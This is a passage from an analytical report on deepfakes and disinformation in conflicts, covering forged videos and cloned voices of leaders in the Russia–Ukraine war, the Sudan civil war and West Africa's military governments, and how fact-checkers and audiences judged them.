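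A forger would need better timing more than better software to remove the remaining conditions. The same video would have been harder to answer during a communications blackout, or if Zelensky had been out of public view for a week, as Gabon's president had been for months. Gregory raised a similar concern in 2022 about places where a poor fake can create doubt and nobody can easily challenge it.

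All four conditions were present in March 2022, so the case can't show which mattered most. The later forgeries provide a little more evidence, because each lacked at least one condition.

### Putin's emergency address

A deepfake of Vladimir Putin announcing Russia's surrender and telling soldiers to go home "while you're alive" was circulating by the day the Zelensky video appeared. Twomey and colleagues traced it to Reddit in the first week of March, where the person who posted it said it was fake. That post came before the Zelensky video, which counts against Holroyd and Olorunselu's impression that the deepfake was retaliation.

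The forgery of 5 June 2023 was more serious because it reached people through broadcasters they used every day. Intruders replaced the programmes of Mir, a television and radio company, with an emergency address falsely attributed to Putin. It reached viewers and listeners in the Russian border regions of Belgorod, Voronezh and Rostov. The speaker said that Ukrainian troops had entered three regions and that he was declaring martial law. Semafor's *Putin deep fake broadcast in parts of Russia declares martial law* adds that he warned of a general mobilisation. The Moscow Times' *Radio Waves Air Fake Putin 'State of Emergency' Address* (2023) describes the voice as probably artificially generated. The Kremlin confirmed that Putin had made no such address, but how the intruders produced the voice and picture remains unclear.

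The story was plausible where people heard it. DW reported that shelling had already forced some residents of the border area to leave, and that Moscow had accused Ukrainian troops of a raid into Belgorod, which Kyiv denied. The fake also included an order to evacuate. If people had obeyed it, they would have filled the roads in a region where an army was moving.

The intrusion lasted 37 minutes, from 12:41 to 13:18, according to a statement by Mir quoted in Muzaffar's *Deepfake Putin declares martial law and cries* (2023). The company and the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, denied that day that the address was genuine. Belgorod officials called it a deepfake intended to "sow panic". That is one side's account of the motive, and Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Faked Putin TV Speech of Attack on Russia, Kremlin Says* (2023) found no indication of who was responsible.

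The only documented reaction is that residents of Voronezh told the authorities somebody had hacked the radio. Officials there described it as "another" hack. Hackers had regularly hijacked Russian stations to broadcast anti-war messages, and listeners' familiarity with these hacks may have worked as accidental prebunking. The state and the broadcaster issued the denial without Putin needing to appear, and normal programmes resumed.

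### General Zaluzhny and the march on Kyiv

By November 2023 Ukraine's counteroffensive had stalled, and there was talk of a rift between Zelensky and the commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhny. On the evening of 7 November an opposition member of parliament wrote on Facebook that the defence minister had asked for Zaluzhny's dismissal. He deleted the post after 20 minutes and called it a mistake, but pro-Russian Telegram channels had quickly picked it up, according to Detector Media.

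At 8:33 that evening, a Telegram channel called Radio Trukha, which had borrowed the name of a popular Ukrainian network, posted a fake video of Zaluzhny. According to StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, the speaker accuses Zelensky of killing Zaluzhny's aide and ruining the counteroffensive, calls citizens onto the streets, and tells soldiers to disobey criminal orders and enter Kyiv. A second video followed at 2:16 a.m. on a channel with a similar name. According to Kyiv Post, the fake Zaluzhny complains in it that the media have predictably dismissed his appeal as a deepfake, presenting the correction as further evidence of a cover-up.

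StopFake exposed the first video mainly by finding its probable source, an address Zaluzhny had recorded on 18 February 2022, before the full-scale invasion. That recording is much stronger evidence than StopFake's other findings. The lighting in the fake flickered, and the eyelids and mouth moved unnaturally. StopFake also ran the clip through Deepware, the detection tool that had misled viewers in Myanmar, and this time it correctly flagged the clip.

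The state's Center for Countering Disinformation published its rebuttal on 8 November, so the official correction took between a few hours and a day. *Deepfakes as Digital Propaganda* (Bronovytska, 2024) reports that the Radio Trukha post had 385,200 views a year later, and argues that the video caused more confusion than the Zelensky one because it was harder to recognise. The view count can't establish that, since it includes people who came later to see a famous fake. No march on Kyiv took place, and a DFRLab review of cases up to April 2024 concluded that AI-manipulated videos had "yet to fool a broad audience".

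Andrii Yusov, a spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence, said the Zaluzhny fakes were meant to demoralise society, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Deepfakes with Ukraine's army chief* (2023). RBC-Ukraine reported that forgers tried the same story again when reports of Zaluzhny's resignation circulated, by altering his Armed Forces Day address of December 2023. The story was harder to dismiss than the surrender video. Ukrainians had good reason to think that Zelensky would not capitulate in March 2022, but a quarrel between a president and a general is ordinary, and it would have been hard to advise people to disbelieve every report of one.

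### Danilov and the Crocus City Hall attack

On the evening of 22 March 2024, gunmen killed at least 139 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert hall near Moscow. The Islamic State group claimed responsibility. At 22:13 GMT, about five hours after the first reports, the Russian channel NTV showed a clip of Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council. He seemed to say on Ukrainian television that it was "a lot of fun" in Moscow and that he hoped to arrange such fun more often. The presenter introduced the clip as confirmation of Ukraine's involvement.

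BBC's *Moscow attack* identified the clip as a splice of two interviews available on YouTube. The footage of Danilov came from a 19 March interview, and the rest came from an interview with Ukraine's military intelligence chief three days earlier. Danilov does not say the words in the original interview, so the video was certainly altered, but the origin of the voice is less certain. Audio specialists at Liverpool John Moores University found signs of editing but could not be certain that AI had generated the speech. Gregory thought it seemed to be a voice clone. Lead Stories' *Ukrainian Defense Official Oleksiy Danilov Did Not Describe Moscow Concert Hall Attack* (2024) reported that a voice-generation company's website rated the audio "very likely" to be a product of its software. Together, these findings make a deepfake very probable.

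Coynash's *Russian propaganda TV broadcast deepfake video to blame Ukraine* (2024) reports that the independent Russian news site Meduza exposed the clip shortly after the broadcast, and that Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation did so on 23 March. The broadcaster's allies still used it. NewsGuard's *A video shows Ukrainian official Oleksiy Danilov stating Ukraine played a role* (2024) found the clip on the channel of Zvezda, the Russian defence ministry's network, and in a post by the state television host Olga Skabeeva that had 156,200 views by 25 March. By then she had added a note that Danilov might be the creation of a neural network, but she left the post up with its accusation. The claim also spread in at least seven other languages.

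In 2022, the hackers had to break into a station, whose staff then denounced them. This time the station, NTV, distributed the fake itself. The BBC noted that NTV belongs to state-controlled Gazprom and is Russia's third most popular channel. The fake's poor quality, which the Ukrainian centre called obvious from the first second, mattered much less. Danilov's ability to deny the words also mattered much less, because a Russian audience had little reason to trust him.

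The clip gave propagandists another excuse to call for strikes, as Coynash describes, but Russia's official accusation against Ukraine did not depend on it. Bronovytska writes that fact-checkers exposed the clip before it could serve as a pretext for the military response that former president Dmitry Medvedev had vowed. However, Medvedev made his threat at 19:27 GMT, almost three hours before NTV showed the clip, and pro-Kremlin commentators had begun blaming Kyiv an hour before that. When Putin accused Ukraine the next day, he relied on a claim that the attackers had been fleeing towards a prepared border crossing.

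Yusov suggested, based on the old footage and the quality of the graphics, that the clip had been prepared in advance, which would imply foreknowledge of the attack. Neither is strong evidence, because the interviews were public and five hours is long enough to splice two of them and clone a voice.

### Smaller audiences

A video call was the forgery that most clearly deceived its targets. Members of Ukraine's International Legion, a unit of foreign volunteers, spoke on Zoom to someone they thought was former president Petro Poroshenko and agreed with inflammatory remarks about Zelensky. DFRLab describes the footage of Poroshenko as doctored with AI. The callers blamed its visible flaws on a poor connection, and the recording then leaked. The Kyiv Independent attributed the operation to Russian disinformation actors. The call reached only a few listeners, on a bad connection and with no other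 sceptical viewers to consult, so three of the four conditions that protected Ukraine in March 2022 were missing.

An earlier case shows how easily people overuse the word "deepfake" for such calls. In June 2022 the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna each spoke by video to someone posing as Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv, until his odd questions gave him away. Officials and newspapers called it a deepfake. Two Russian pranksters, Vovan and Lexus, claimed responsibility for the calls but did not explain their method. Twomey and colleagues think it more likely that somebody stitched together clips from an old interview or used lip-sync software. It is not known whether AI was used at all.

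### Doubt about authentic footage

Twomey and colleagues also studied how people talked about deepfakes during the first months of the war. They searched Twitter for posts from January through July 2022 that contained "deepfake" together with "Zelensky", "Putin" or "Ukraine", and found 4,869. They kept 1,231, mostly in English with some in German and French, after discarding bare news links, duplicates, posts in other languages and posts with too little text. They then used thematic analysis, labelling each tweet by what it expressed and grouping the labels into broader themes. One researcher did most of the labelling.

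Users called real material a deepfake in 60 tweets, correctly pointed out the signs of an actual deepfake in only 11, and argued that a video was not a deepfake in 25. Many of the false accusations concerned footage in which Putin's hand seemed to pass through a microphone. This perceived deepfake was a video artefact, but users took it as proof that he was ill or in hiding, much as Gabonese viewers had read Ali Bongo's face. In another 85 tweets, users said that fears of deepfakes had weakened their trust in footage from the war, and in 21 they called the whole war a deepfake.

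Almost nobody in the sample believed an actual deepfake, but this finding is limited because anyone who believed the surrender video would have had no reason to write "deepfake" and so would not have been sampled. For the same reason, the counts of 60 and 11 cover only posts that mention deepfakes and can't show how often the public misjudges video. The sample also excludes Ukrainian and Russian posts, so it mostly describes Western onlookers. The researchers avoided combat footage on ethical grounds and found only two incidents in which people mistook real war footage for deepfakes.

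The study is relevant to the downsides of prebunking. In 36 tweets, people responded to the Zelensky video as something they had expected, which suggests that the warnings had spread well beyond Ukraine. A collection of tweets can't show whether the same warnings contributed to the doubts about authentic footage. Twomey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training made people better at spotting deepfakes but reduced their ability to recognise real videos by 9%.

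They found more direct signs of harm in reactions to Ukraine's own synthetic material. The government had released a computer-generated film of Paris under bombardment and, in April 2022, an openly labelled deepfake of Putin confessing to war crimes in Mariupol. In 15 tweets, people distrusted other Ukrainian evidence because the government had shown how well it could fake a video. The number is small, and some of those users may have distrusted Ukraine already. The researchers nevertheless advise governments that depend on public trust not to use deepfakes in their messaging.

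## Sudan since 2023: cloned voices and a commander believed dead

When hackers published the forged surrender in March 2022, Ukraine's president responded within about half an hour, and a functioning press reported his response. Forgers have had better conditions in Sudan. The war there began on 15 April 2023 between the Sudanese Armed Forces (SAF), the regular army under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group under General Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. The two men had governed together after a coup in October 2021. The war has killed tens of thousands of people and driven nearly 12 million from their homes.

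On the first day of the war, the RSF seized the national broadcaster and the Khartoum district where the newspapers had their presses. By November, 26 newspapers had stopped publishing, according to *Sudan Wartime Online Propaganda* (el Obeid, 2026). Only 28.7% of the population has internet access, so many people hear about online recordings by word of mouth.

### The voice of a president nobody had seen

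In late August 2023, an anonymous TikTok account called The Voice of Sudan began posting what it said were leaked recordings of Omar al-Bashir, the ruler the army had overthrown in 2019. Al-Bashir had not appeared in public for a year and was reportedly very ill. The account posted dozens of clips, many as grainy as a bad phone line, and they drew hundreds of thousands of views.

The BBC's *AI* (2023) established that the clips were voice clones. A Sudan specialist told the BBC that the voice sounded right but that he doubted such a sick man could speak so clearly. The proof came from a user of X, formerly Twitter, who recognised the words. The first clip, in which al-Bashir seemed to criticise Burhan, matched a live Facebook broadcast made two days earlier by a commentator known as Al Insirafi. The voices were not much alike, but the two recordings ran in perfect sync. Hany Farid, the forensics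 specialist who had looked at the Gabonese video, saw similar patterns of speech and silence in both. The BBC traced at least four more clips to Al Insirafi's broadcasts.

Somebody had evidently used voice conversion software, which works from a spoken performance instead of a script. This is particularly useful in Sudan because a Sudanese speaker can supply the dialect. Mohamed Sabry, a Sudanese AI researcher, says in African Arguments' *The Deepfake is a powerful weapon in the war in Sudan* that cloning models handle Sudanese dialects badly and that even inexperienced listeners notice the robotic tone. But a forger who uses voice conversion can be exposed if the original performance is online, as happened when StopFake found the speech behind the fake Zaluzhny video.

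Responsibility for the clips is much less clear. The BBC found no evidence that Al Insirafi was involved. The account's owner denied misleading anyone and claimed to be explaining the country's situation "in my style". TikTok removed the account after the BBC made contact. Small Wars Journal's *Violent Non-State Actors and Generative AI in Warfare* (2026) attributes the clips to a source associated with the RSF and adds that they led some of al-Bashir's supporters to abandon the army. The BBC established neither point. The clips regularly targeted Burhan, the army's commander, which might suggest RSF involvement, but people on the army's side criticised him too. The words in the clips came from a man whom el Obeid counts among the army's most popular online supporters.

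The al-Bashir clips may not have been the first of their kind. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1088* describes an audio message from April 2023 in which the US ambassador, John Godfrey, seemed to set out a plan to impose changes on Sudan. African Arguments describes a video with a similar message, about a plan to reduce the influence of Islam. The Daily Mail identified that video as fake in August 2023. *Incident 1088* states only that someone "reportedly" used cloning tools, so the audio is best classed as undetermined.

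### A forged order and a joke on state television

In mid-March 2024 Jonny Gould, a television and radio presenter, posted a recording on X and said it was Burhan talking to his deputy chief of operations. The voice attributed to Burhan orders the killing of civilians, the deployment of snipers and the occupation of buildings. The post had about 230,000 views, and hundreds of people shared it, including well-known Sudanese politicians. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, investigated the recording and found that it was AI-generated.

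Another recording from the same month began as a joke. Obai Alsadig, a Sudanese man with no obvious political affiliation, used AI to fake a secret meeting at which RSF leaders and civilian politicians from the Forces of Freedom and Change, a pro-democracy coalition, plot a coup. He declared it fake and told African Arguments that the dialogue was weak and sarcastic and that he had wanted to show how easily anyone could make such a recording. Journalists and army-controlled national television still shared it as authentic before it was taken down.

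The dialogue may have been weak, but it matched what the army was already saying. According to el Obeid, the army and its supporters maintain that the RSF planned a coup in advance with help from part of that same coalition. An editor who accepted this could see the recording as the missing evidence. An earlier deepfake, from September 2023, showed Hemedti singing in praise of the army he was fighting. Viewers recognized it as satire, probably because nobody's account of the war depended on it being real.

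The broadcast is one of the few cases in which a state institution is known to have spread a deepfake, though there is no evidence that its staff knew it was fake. The Sovereign Council, the ruling body that Burhan heads, also circulated an AI-generated video of Jebel Marra, a mountain area in Darfur, on its official accounts. Mohamed cites this as an example of how official communication is normalizing such material.

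### A politician disowns his own voice

In a recording leaked in July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol talks with Nour al-Daem Taha and Abdelwahab Jameel. According to Mohamed, the three men express embarrassing views on the 2018 revolution and prominent political leaders. African Arguments adds that Ardol mocks the head of the army and seems willing to accept any offer from the RSF.

Ardol responded on X with a "joint public statement" from himself and Taha. He blamed hostile media operations and claimed that his opponents had generated the conversation from publicly available samples of the two men's voices. "It is now easy to imitate anyone's voice," he wrote, "even those who are deceased." The last phrase alluded to Hemedti, whom many of Ardol's readers believed dead.

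One commenter on the recording pointed out that three people were talking and that a satellite navigation device could be heard in the background, and said that two voices overlapped at one point in a way AI could not yet produce. Others thought no program could produce the local slang and private jokes. These arguments were reasonable in 2023 but are much weaker now. They also did not rule out the possibility that a forger had spliced cloned sentences into a real conversation.

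Mohamed classes the recording as authentic, citing public investigations and the African Arguments article. That article treats Ardol's statement as an example of the liar's dividend but describes no forensic test, so the evidence for authenticity is good but not conclusive. If the recording is authentic, Ardol tried to dismiss real evidence as fake and, judging by the replies, had almost no success.

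### A commander believed dead

The rumour that Hemedti was dead began without AI. On 21 April 2023, six days into the war, a fake Twitter account in the RSF's name posted a message mourning his death, which received more than 1.7 million views. The New Arab's *Blue tick Twitter account fakes Sudanese general Hemedti's death* (2023) reported that the account carried a blue tick at a time when Twitter was removing and reissuing ticks in bulk. El Obeid instead describes the incident as a hack of the RSF's real account. The RSF denied the death and blamed the army.

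Hemedti's absence from public view then made the rumour of his death easy to believe. After appearing outside the presidential palace in late April, he stayed out of sight for three months and communicated by occasional voice notes, according to Middle East Eye's *Sudan*. Geeska's *How fake news and information blackouts are shaping war Sudan* recounts that Sudan's ambassador to Libya declared on television that Hemedti was dead and claimed to know it from personal information. Supporters of the army dismissed each new recording as AI-generated.

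Forensic specialists examined at least two of these recordings. *Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo Audio Clip* (2023) is a case file on an audio message of 22 May. One company, Medex Forensics, found stretches of pure digital silence, which suggested that the message had at least been carefully edited. Another, DeepMedia, split the message into overlapping two-second pieces and ran them through a classifier it had trained on more than a million synthetic samples, some of them in Arabic. The company judged the message authentic with 98% confidence.

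As with the scores in Myanmar, that figure is not the probability that the recording was real. The test made a cloned voice less likely, but DeepMedia acknowledged that it had not trained the classifier on several generators and that the classifier could not detect a message spliced together from old speeches. The missing generators included voice conversion programs, the type of software that somebody used on al-Bashir's voice three months later.

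On 28 July the RSF released a video of Hemedti among his soldiers. Three teams examined it for *Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo- video Jul 28, 2023* (2023) and found no consistent evidence of a deepfake. A team at the University of Campinas in Brazil checked his face frame by frame and found no manipulation. The company Reality Defender ran four detectors. Two found nothing, one gave no result because the picture quality was so low, and the team disregarded the fourth for the same reason. The most useful evidence was a cameraman visible at the edge of the picture about 70 seconds in, whose monitor shows the same scene closely in sync. A forger generating much of the scene would have had to generate it twice. Medex noted that this did not rule out changes to the face or the sound.

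None of this could have persuaded someone determined to believe Hemedti was dead, because AI was only one of the ways people explained away the video. Some said that the man in it was a double or Hemedti's twin, and others that he was a humanoid robot. A test for face swaps can't rule out a double, so believers could dismiss any recording, even one that passed. Sudan Tribune's *Disinformation and deepfakes emerge as silent killers in Sudan's digital war* (2026) reports that one prominent pro-army broadcaster analysed Hemedti's voice and movements and announced that the figure was either an AI robot or a double who had had plastic surgery.

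In-person meetings are harder to dismiss as fake than recordings. Radio Dabanga, in an article that el Obeid cites, reported that Rwanda's president received Hemedti in January 2024. Hemedti's 2023 recordings should therefore count as authentic, and the disbelief in them as the largest known case of a perceived deepfake in the war. Any army supporters who called the recordings fake while knowing they were real were also attempting to exploit the liar's dividend, but nobody can say how many knew. Sudan Tribune describes the campaign as an effort to disrupt the RSF's tribal and military base. There is little sign that it succeeded. The RSF captured Wad Madani, the capital of Al-Jazirah state, in December 2023, eight months after its leader's supposed death.

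The campaign did better with the public. In a survey by Beam Reports, which Mohamed summarises, 33.1% of 557 respondents said they felt happy when they heard that Hemedti was dead. Of the 378 who had seen a video of him afterwards, 52.6% believed it was real and 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure.

The 47.4% includes people who were only uncertain and people who may have suspected a double, so it is not the share of Sudanese who thought AI had generated Hemedti. Mohamed does not describe how Beam Reports found its respondents, and a representative sample was hardly possible in a country at war. Even so, about half of these viewers were not convinced that Hemedti was alive, although he regularly released recordings.

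Gabon's president had faced the same suspicion, but many Sudanese had reason to hope the rumour was true. Mohamed suggests that some people would have seen Hemedti's death as a just punishment, and others as a chance for the war to end.

### What the comments on X can tell

To study why people accept or reject such recordings, Mohamed compared comments on X under posts that contained a confirmed deepfake with comments under posts about authentic material. Mohamed collected the most-liked written replies to each post, removed those with profanity, and labelled the rest in three passes as trusting, distrusting, indifferent or irrelevant. Mohamed then assigned each distrusting comment one to three themes based on the reasons it gave. The results cover Gould's post of the forged Burhan recording and Ardol's denial of the authentic one.

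| | Gould's post | Ardol's denial |
|---|---|---|
| The recording | Generated | Authentic |
| Comments analysed | 106 | 105 |
| Distrusted the post | 82.1% | 91.4% |
| Trusted the post | 9.4% | 1.9% |
| Share of coded themes that concerned AI | 10.3% (it was fake or AI-made) | 35.2% (it was not AI) |

Most commenters rejected a fake, and almost all rejected a false claim that something was fake. But the label describes trust in the whole post, including its caption and author, and distrust was the right answer in both cases. A reader who disbelieved everything on X would have scored perfectly, so these results can't distinguish discernment from blanket distrust. That would require a truthful post about an authentic recording. Mohamed's design listed one, by a user called Salah Manaa, but the paper gives no results for it.

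Of the themes coded in the reasons people gave under Gould's post, 37% concerned the source. Commenters called him an ignorant outsider, accused him of taking money from the RSF or the United Arab Emirates, which has close ties to the RSF's leaders, or saw the post as Israeli propaganda. Another 19.2% involved disputes over facts, such as Gould's description of Burhan as head of the Muslim Brotherhood in Sudan, and 15.1% were expressions of support for the army or its commander.

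The 10.3% for AI is a share of themes, although Mohamed presents it as a share of comments. The published percentages fit a total of 146 themes, of which 15 concerned AI. Roughly one in six of the 87 distrusting comments therefore said that the recording was fake, which is a higher share than 10.3% but still a small minority. People discussed AI much more under Ardol's denial, where he had raised it himself. By the same calculation, 45 of the 96 distrusting comments there, nearly half, argued directly against the use of AI.

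Some of the distrusting comments on Gould's post came from people who seem to have believed the fake. Mohamed labelled 16.4% of the themes, or about 24 comments, "agree with the footage but disagree with the narrative". One such commenter defended the fake order, arguing that the buildings mentioned in it stood near military sites, which the RSF would bomb first, so the army might as well use them. The label also covers comments that rejected the caption without mentioning whether the recording was real. If all 24 or so are added to the ten trusting comments, as many as 34 of the 106, about a third, may have come from people who accepted the recording. The 9.4% usually reported as deceived is therefore a lower bound within this sample.

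Mohamed concludes that people judged the recordings mainly by their own politics and by who had posted them, and that their resistance to the fake gives "a misleading sense of safety". A forgery from a trusted source, with a caption that suited its audience, might have convinced far more people. Alsadig's satire supports this. It confirmed one side's story, and an institution on that side broadcast it, though the same institution would have dismissed Gould's recording.

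The evidence for anything more general is thin. Ardol's denial convinced two commenters and Gould's post convinced ten, a difference too small to support Mohamed's tentative suggestion that false denials deceive fewer people than deepfakes do. Sorting by likes favours whichever camp is larger or better organised, and X's algorithm had already influenced who saw each post. The two posts also differed in language, author and date. Most importantly, Mohamed had to infer beliefs from comments. He acknowledges most of these problems and proposes experiments in which researchers control what people see.

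### The fall of El Fasher

On 26 October 2025 the RSF captured El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur and the army's last stronghold in the region, after a siege of nearly 18 months. RSF fighters then killed people there on a large scale and filmed some of the killings. The Centre for Information Resilience's *RSF takeover of El Fasher* (2025) verified footage of mass detentions and killings north-west of the city, filmed within three kilometres of each other on a route civilians used to flee. One commander, Elfateh Abdullah Idris Adam, known as Abu Lulu, appears in at least six recordings executing detainees or firing at bodies. The Centre's *El Fasher A Timeline of Violence Following the RSF Takeover* (2026) also identified the RSF's deputy commander in the city on 26 October and 4 November.

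Satellite images independently corroborate the fighters' videos. Researchers at Yale University found clusters of objects and discoloured ground in the images, consistent with bodies and blood.

Authentic footage was too gruesome or too scarce to meet a sudden demand for images of Sudan, and synthetic media took its place. In one widely shared video, a woman stands in ruins with two children and cries to Arabs and Muslims for help. Boufous (2025), in *A Wave of AI-Generated Videos Surges Amid Sudan War*, a report for the fact-checking site Misbar, traced it to a TikTok account, where it had more than 30 million views and 174,000 comments. A detection tool rated the video as probably AI-generated. The account's history was stronger evidence, because until a week earlier it had posted invented scenes of toddlers and cats. It then switched to Sudan and published 21 videos of weeping women and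 hungry children, only one of which was labelled. A second account, which mostly posted AI videos about Gaza, had about 37 on Sudan, also with only one labelled.

Labels did not help much where they existed. On 28 October, Khoubaib Ben Ziou, who calls himself a creative AI specialist, posted a clip of a woman holding a child in a desert trench, with the shadows of two armed men falling across them. His caption said the clip was AI-generated, and it carried his watermark. It also had visible flaws, as the shadows do not move and the boy's trousers change colour. DW's *Fact check* (2025) describes how the Syrian internet personality Jamil Al-Hasaan nevertheless used the clip in an emotional appeal to his followers, who number more than 2.4 million on Instagram.

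Al-Hasaan's appeal also included authentic footage with a false description. It shows a mother and three children flinching at gunfire, and one post that presented it as RSF soldiers terrorising a family had almost 13 million views. DW found an upload of the video dated 12 September, six weeks before the city fell. DW's Arabic speakers concluded from the dialogue that the men were on the army's side. The men ask the woman whether she has links to the RSF, and she replies that the RSF arrested her husband. According to Al Bawaba's *What's the truth behind video of Sudanese mother, 3 children*, the TikTok account that first posted the clip usually shows a force allied with the army.

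A third kind of error involved genuine images. After the Yale findings appeared, people searched Google Maps for more bloodstains, and a TikTok video of their supposed discoveries drew nearly 10 million views within days. The Google Maps images dated from March 2024. Journalists at the Belgian broadcaster VRT found the same marks in images from before the war and thought they might show a cattle slaughterhouse, according to EBU Spotlight's *Sudan's 'forgotten war' sparks fake viral content*.

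Most of the people who shared these items probably wanted to help the victims, but they also gave the RSF actual fakes to cite. According to Citizen Digital's *The war in Sudan* (2025), the spokesman of Tasis, the RSF-led political alliance, said that the army's Islamist allies had fabricated many of the videos and that anyone could see this on closer examination. The article, an unsigned agency piece, itself described the capture of the city as a liberation. In *حرب الأكاذيب في الفاشر*, Sidahmed (2025), a founding leader of the alliance, claimed that the investigative group Bellingcat and Sky News Arabia had examined 37 images and videos and found most of them AI-generated, altered or taken from other conflicts. This is one party's account of other people's findings, and it is not evidence against the footage that the Centre for Information Resilience verified.

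The RSF also denied that its men had killed 460 patients and health workers at a hospital in El Fasher, and responded with videos of its fighters handing out aid, according to AFP's *Sudan's parallel war on social media* (2025). DW reports that after AFP had verified a clip of Abu Lulu shooting unarmed men at close range, the RSF released a video that appeared to show him in prison. His apparent imprisonment was inconsistent with dismissing the executions as invented.

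The denials were a clear attempt to exploit the liar's dividend, since they came from people in a position to know the truth. Whether they worked is unknown, because nobody has published a survey of how many Sudanese, or people in the states that deal with the RSF, came to doubt the killings.

### Who used AI, and how much of it there was

Small Wars Journal attributes the al-Bashir clips and the forged Burhan recording to the RSF or its affiliates. It also suggests that the army began using AI images after El Fasher fell, citing the mother in the trench and the sobbing elderly woman, but fact-checkers traced those images to individual creators with no known link to the army. One was Ben Ziou. The other makes many similar videos about news events and has shown on Facebook how he instructs ChatGPT to produce his material. The account that had switched from cats to Sudan looks more like a business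 that follows the news for views than a propaganda outlet.

Both sides run organised propaganda. Researchers have documented a network of more than 900 accounts that boosted the RSF, and a group of pages, operating mostly from Turkey and Syria, that supported the army and had 787,000 followers. After El Fasher, accounts in the Emirates, Israel and the Western far right coordinated a false story that Islamists were killing Christians in Sudan, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE Israel far right influencers invented Christian killings Sudan says report*. These networks mostly repeated slogans, rumours and old pictures, and did not need AI-generated recordings.

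The best evidence of organised use of AI comes from the Thomson Foundation's *Information Manipulation in Sudan*, a study based on interviews and social media monitoring. It describes the RSF's operation as technically sophisticated, using public relations consultants, foreign backing and "AI-enhanced imagery", and finds that the army relies more on volume and official authority. The term "AI-enhanced imagery" is loose, and could cover a polished poster as well as a faked image of an atrocity. The RSF's reach had also shrunk by then, because Meta and X had removed its main accounts. El Obeid reports that the RSF accounted for 1.27% of 29.2 million posts, comments and reactions about the war in the first half of 2025, against about 30% for the army.

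The army's use of AI is documented mainly through state television and the Sovereign Council, and the RSF's use through a general description. Nobody has shown that either command ordered the individual deepfakes that became famous.

Sources also disagree on how common synthetic media has become. Mohamed found that it remained limited and that most falsehoods were text or recycled footage. Darfur24, summarising the Thomson Foundation's work, reports "widespread use of AI-generated material" alongside recycled footage. Timing may partly explain the difference, since Mohamed interviewed Beam Reports and another specialist in August 2025, while the Thomson Foundation studied online discussion in September and October, when El Fasher fell. Neither provides a count. In 2024, Beam Reports said it could not see a significant increase over the previous six months.

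Recycled footage is easier to find than AI-generated material. Sky News Arabia illustrated a story about Islamic State fighters in Sudan with a clip from Somalia. RSF supporters passed off a video from India as an air strike on army headquarters, and army supporters presented a visit by Burhan to Umm Rawaba as a visit to besieged El Fasher. In October 2025 Algeria's representative at the United Nations cited a photograph of a public hanging as evidence of RSF abuses, although it had appeared in Chad months earlier. Noon Post reports that the material circulating after El Fasher fell included some AI-generated items among many older ones.

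By number of items, recycled footage has probably been a larger problem than synthetic media throughout the war. But the AI-generated woman in the ruins had more than twice the views of the misdescribed mother and children, and both had far more than the forged Burhan recording. Most of those viewers were presumably outside Sudan, since few people in the country have the means to watch TikTok. The fake misled foreign viewers about one scene but not about the war, because people in El Fasher were in fact suffering.

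Inside the country, the best-documented harm came from cruder material. Sudan Tribune describes a man who fled Khartoum after an unverified Facebook page announced that the army or its enemies would soon wipe out his neighbourhood. Robbers took his sick mother's medical supplies on the road, and she died. The newspaper also reports that coordinated rumours drove more than 15,000 people from parts of Khartoum North and Omdurman in one night in May 2023, and that looters emptied their homes. In other states, anonymous groups sent WhatsApp warnings with fabricated audio of screaming women and explosions. It is not known whether anyone used AI to make that audio, and an ordinary recording would have worked as well.

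Someone who works with Sudan's volunteer relief groups told the Thomson Foundation about a worse case. In a Facebook post, a pro-army influencer accused volunteers in Shambat, a district of greater Khartoum, of collaborating with the RSF. Within 48 hours, a drone hit an emergency kitchen and killed six volunteers and three children. The timing does not prove that the accusation led to the strike.

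## West Africa's military governments and a coup that never happened

Most of the documented synthetic media in West Africa praises a ruler, Captain Ibrahim Traoré of Burkina Faso, whereas the best-known forgeries in Sudan attacked one side or the other in a war. A false rumour of a coup in Côte d'Ivoire also spread very widely in May 2025, and the people who spread it barely needed AI.

Since August 2020, soldiers have taken power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger, Gabon and Guinea-Bissau, in some of them more than once. *Inside the Coup that Never Happened*, by the disinformation research group DAIDAC, counts at least ten coup attempts in Africa between August 2020 and August 2024. Many people in the region have therefore seen reports of gunfire in a capital followed by a real change of government, so a new rumour is plausible even without evidence. The military rulers of Mali, Burkina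 Faso and Niger, who formed the Alliance of Sahel States in 2023, have broken with France, the former colonial power, and moved closer to Russia.

### Invented Americans

Traoré seized power in September 2022. The following January, two videos circulated on WhatsApp in which friendly English-speaking presenters urged the people of Burkina Faso to support the new authorities. One presenter introduced herself as Alisha, a pan-Africanist. VICE's *Someone Made AI Videos of ‘Americans’ Backing a Military Coup* (2023) confirmed that the videos were made with Synthesia, a commercial service whose computer-generated presenters read out any text a customer types. They were not deepfakes of any known person.

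Synthesia banned the customer but would not name them. Its chief executive said the script contained no explicit language, so a moderator needed to know the politics of Burkina Faso to see a problem. Some Twitter users blamed the Russian mercenary company Wagner, without evidence. Ibrahima Maiga, a commentator who supported the new regime, had posted one of the clips on Facebook. He told VICE that he had found it on WhatsApp and had not known it was made with AI, and he seems to have deleted the post soon afterwards. The videos probably persuaded few people because they were so stilted.

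### The 25-minute speech

The videos of 2025 were much more popular. In one, Traoré stands at a podium for more than 25 minutes and attacks the way Western media portray Africa. One copy on Facebook received 626,000 likes.

Full Fact's *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* (2025) describes how the British fact-checkers sent the video to WITNESS's forensic service, whose specialists found that the sound wave was unusual for a live press conference and that other features of the audio suggested a text-to-speech program. Traoré's right ear also appears twice in one stretch of the video. They judged it "likely AI-manipulated" but said that nobody could prove how it was made without the source material.

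Full Fact then found the probable source, a photograph of Traoré at the Russia–Africa summit in St Petersburg in July 2023. His posture and the creases in his uniform match the video exactly. A small red light and a shadow on his right arm fit the microphone in the photograph but not the larger one in the video. Somebody had apparently animated the photograph and changed the background. The speaker also gives his age as 34, but Traoré was 37. The video is a deepfake, and the matching photograph is better evidence of this than anything in the audio.

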